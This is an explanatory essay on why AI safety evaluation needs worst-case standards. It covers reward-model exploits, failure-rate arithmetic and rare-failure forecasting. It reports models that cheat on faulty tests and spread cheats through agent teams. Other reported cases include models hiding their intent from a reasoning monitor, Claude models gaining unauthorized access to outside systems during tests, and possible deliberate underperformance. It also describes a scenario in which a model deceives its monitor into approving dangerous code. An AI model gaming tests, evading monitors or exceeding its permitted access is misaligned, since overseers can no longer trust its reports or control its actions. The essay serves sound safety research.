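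The risk of exploitation depends on how directly the helper affects training. The researchers rate it as high when a learned reward model supplies the training signal. They rate it as low to medium when the main model only imitates examples, though imitation can't take a model far beyond human ability. They also rate it as low to medium for tools that only inspect the finished model. But developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model after one failed inspection, and if they adjust the training and try again, the model gets several chances to pass by accident.

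Finding an exploit can take little training. An adversary trained from scratch decisively beat the ordinary version of the Go program KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and a version with extra defenses after 6%. Reward models for language have similar weaknesses. Some gave high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the model being trained for moving too far from its starting point. Human judges can also be fooled, as when one system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

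Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that a vulnerable reward model mainly makes training less efficient. When the main model starts to exploit an error, the people rating its answers see the bad ones and mark them down. The reward model learns from these ratings, and the cycle repeats. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main model currently gives. A less robust reward model needs more human ratings, but Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer.

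In the exchange that followed, a defender of FAR.AI's view doubted that people could supply ratings fast enough, especially once models were learning to do things no human can. They also worried that if training rewarded harmful behavior even for a while, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. Greenblatt thought that exploiting a reward model would mostly make an AI less useful, so companies would have a strong incentive to fix the problem early.

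Greenblatt's cycle works only if the overseer notices the exploit, and his reply assumes that the main model can't fool the people rating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this kind of correction failed. An automated monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent there.

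The overseer in that experiment was a machine, so the result doesn't refute Greenblatt's claim about human raters. It does suggest that automated overseers should withstand as much search as training applies between reliable human checks. This standard is stricter than average accuracy on ordinary answers, but it doesn't require an overseer to resist every conceivable input. Greenblatt also limited his argument to cases where no single failure is disastrous, and thought worst-case robustness would be valuable in other cases.

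### One failure in ten million

Some failures occur in ordinary use, without anyone searching for them. If people use a model $N$ times a day and each use independently has probability $p$ of failure, the expected number of failures is $Np$ per day. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about $1-e^{-Np}$.

A model that is used a billion times a day and fails once in ten million uses will fail about 100 times a day. If each failure is a rude reply or a bug that someone later fixes, most people would consider this an excellent record. But if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the model will almost certainly cause one on its first day. To keep the risk below 1% per year, it would have to fail less than once in 36 trillion uses.

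Very few failures would lead to a catastrophe, of course. Let $s$ be the probability that a given failure does so, which depends on what the model can do, where it is working and what safeguards surround it. The expected number of catastrophes per day is then

$$N\,p\,s$$

At 100 failures a day, $s$ would have to be below about one in 3.7 million to keep the yearly risk under 1%. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting use, making failures rarer or making each failure less dangerous. People can learn from failures they survive and correct, which is a good reason to treat irreversible harm separately, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does.

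This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, which is especially doubtful for copies of the same model. Suppose the main model fails 100 times a day and a monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the main model's, about one failure gets past it every ten days. If the monitor is a copy of the main model with exactly the same blind spots, all 100 could get past it every day.

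### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary tests can't measure rates this low. If a model passes all of $n$ random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million tests. Ruling out one in 36 trillion would take about 110 trillion tests, equivalent to about 300 years of use at a billion uses a day.

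*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test. A query that a model refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer if someone asks again, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

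The method looks at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers expect

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend the curve to larger numbers.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$) of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance ($10^{-3}$). The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have roughly a 2% chance of producing the harmful answer. The small test would probably have recorded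 no failures.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some of the misses must have been huge. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

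The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and forecast its highest probability of choosing options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers might not match what it would do in a real task.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes future queries will resemble the test queries, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt or people who start using a model in new ways. The forecasts also extend to at most about a thousand times the number of test queries, while a model in wide use can receive billions.

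Searching for failures with an optimized attack can turn up failures so rare that they would never happen in practice, and it can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A high attack success rate may therefore be weak evidence about the risk of failures that occur without an attacker.

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of doing this. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ where failures are more common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution $D$:

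$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes a failure}]\right]$$

If a failing input is 1,000 times as common under $q$, it counts for a thousandth as much. But someone has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be as hard as attacking the model.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can work without finding any inputs that cause the failure. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and estimates how often that distribution would produce the failure. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns about 65,000 real examples into more than four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

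Both approaches beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But the models had at most four layers, and the "failure" was the output of one chosen word or word fragment, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still uses single word fragments and the same range of probabilities. These methods are far from being able to estimate how often a model would do something like sabotage a safety test.

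Wu and Hilton want to estimate how likely rare failures are, partly because rare failures can become common when circumstances change. This can happen when someone attacks the model or when it is used in a new workplace.

### Damaging inputs that nobody designed

Vaid's experiments show how ordinary teamwork can have this effect. AI agents worked on programming problems, and their code had to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

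When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. The record labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

The automated check approved these cheats because they passed the tests, and the record showed them to the whole team. This is close to what Garrabrant had in mind, since the process selected and spread a loophole even though nobody meant to corrupt the other agents.

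An innocent-looking instruction could also lead many agents to cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although their record was empty. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the record nearly always labeled it as rejected.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent cheated in every round and nothing carried an accepted label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A failure rate measured on isolated agents would badly underestimate the risk here, and the independence assumed in the earlier arithmetic would not hold.

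Some results were encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks happen in real workplaces. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's good record may not hold elsewhere.

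Real incidents show how much a failure rate depends on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access on and some safeguards off. Although nobody had tried to jailbreak the model, it went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

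Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one case per 47,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first scan had missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four cases and no others as serious, a rate of one per 120 million.

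Each of these figures averages over a different set of situations, so none of them is the model's true failure rate. A model can have an excellent average over all use and still fail regularly in the few situations where it could do serious damage. A developer worried about catastrophe should therefore measure average behavior in those situations separately, even if it doesn't expect an attacker.

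### A judgment based on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers the models the company had as of July 2026. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

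In the earlier formula, this means that $s$ is small, whatever $p$ is. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

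An argument from limited capability has the advantage of not requiring anyone to find the input that would bring out a model's worst values. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even when trying its hardest, a hidden flaw in its values matters much less. But the argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and an average benchmark score doesn't provide one, especially if the model might underperform on purpose. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

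The argument also becomes outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold in a year. On METR's new tasks, that length has reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work for public models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

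As models become more capable, their safety will have to depend more on their values and on outside safeguards. A good record in everyday use provides some evidence about both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied partly on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, visible misconduct, but it can't rule out a failure that happens once in trillions of uses or only when a model has an unusual opportunity.

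Anthropic's *Risk Report* also distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding pervasive misalignment, unless the model hides it. Testers have to guess or search for the contexts that trigger the other kind, and Anthropic concedes that some forms of it may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Worst-case tests are useful for finding context-dependent misalignment even when there is no human attacker, because they can reveal a bad context before it comes up in deployment.

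### When facts need a worst-case standard

Average accuracy is the sensible measure for most factual questions. Hardly anyone gains by tricking a chatbot into giving them the wrong capital of Australia, and users can usually check the answer and recover from a mistake.

That changes when an AI oversees another AI. Suppose a monitor has to decide whether some code is safe, and the model it oversees wrote both the code and its explanation. If that model can find an explanation that convinces the monitor of something false, the monitor will approve dangerous code even though it is trying to prevent harm. The model can then search for arguments that change the monitor's factual beliefs, much as an attacker searches for prompts that get past a chatbot's refusals. The persuasion experiments, in which arguments written by GPT-4o got other models to abandon correct answers, are a crude version of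 this threat.

Agents can also do harm because they are wrong about their situation. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. That false information may not fully explain what they did, but training a model to care about real people gives limited protection if it can be convinced that the people aren't real. FAR.AI's researchers make a similar point about a well-intentioned future AI that a hostile government could trick.

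Some values need only an average-case standard. If a chatbot is occasionally rude because a user worked hard to make it so, the harm is small. A refusal to help with nerve agents needs a much stricter test, because determined people will try to overcome it and one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Evaluators can reasonably use different standards for different tasks, but they should choose based on who or what is searching for a failure, how often the task comes up and whether people could recover from a failure. A chatbot's refusals often need worst-case testing, while average-case testing is usually enough for its knowledge of geography. This justifies much of the current difference between tests of values and tests of knowledge. But a company that also uses the chatbot's underlying model to monitor other AI systems should test its factual judgments against attacks as rigorously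 as its refusals.
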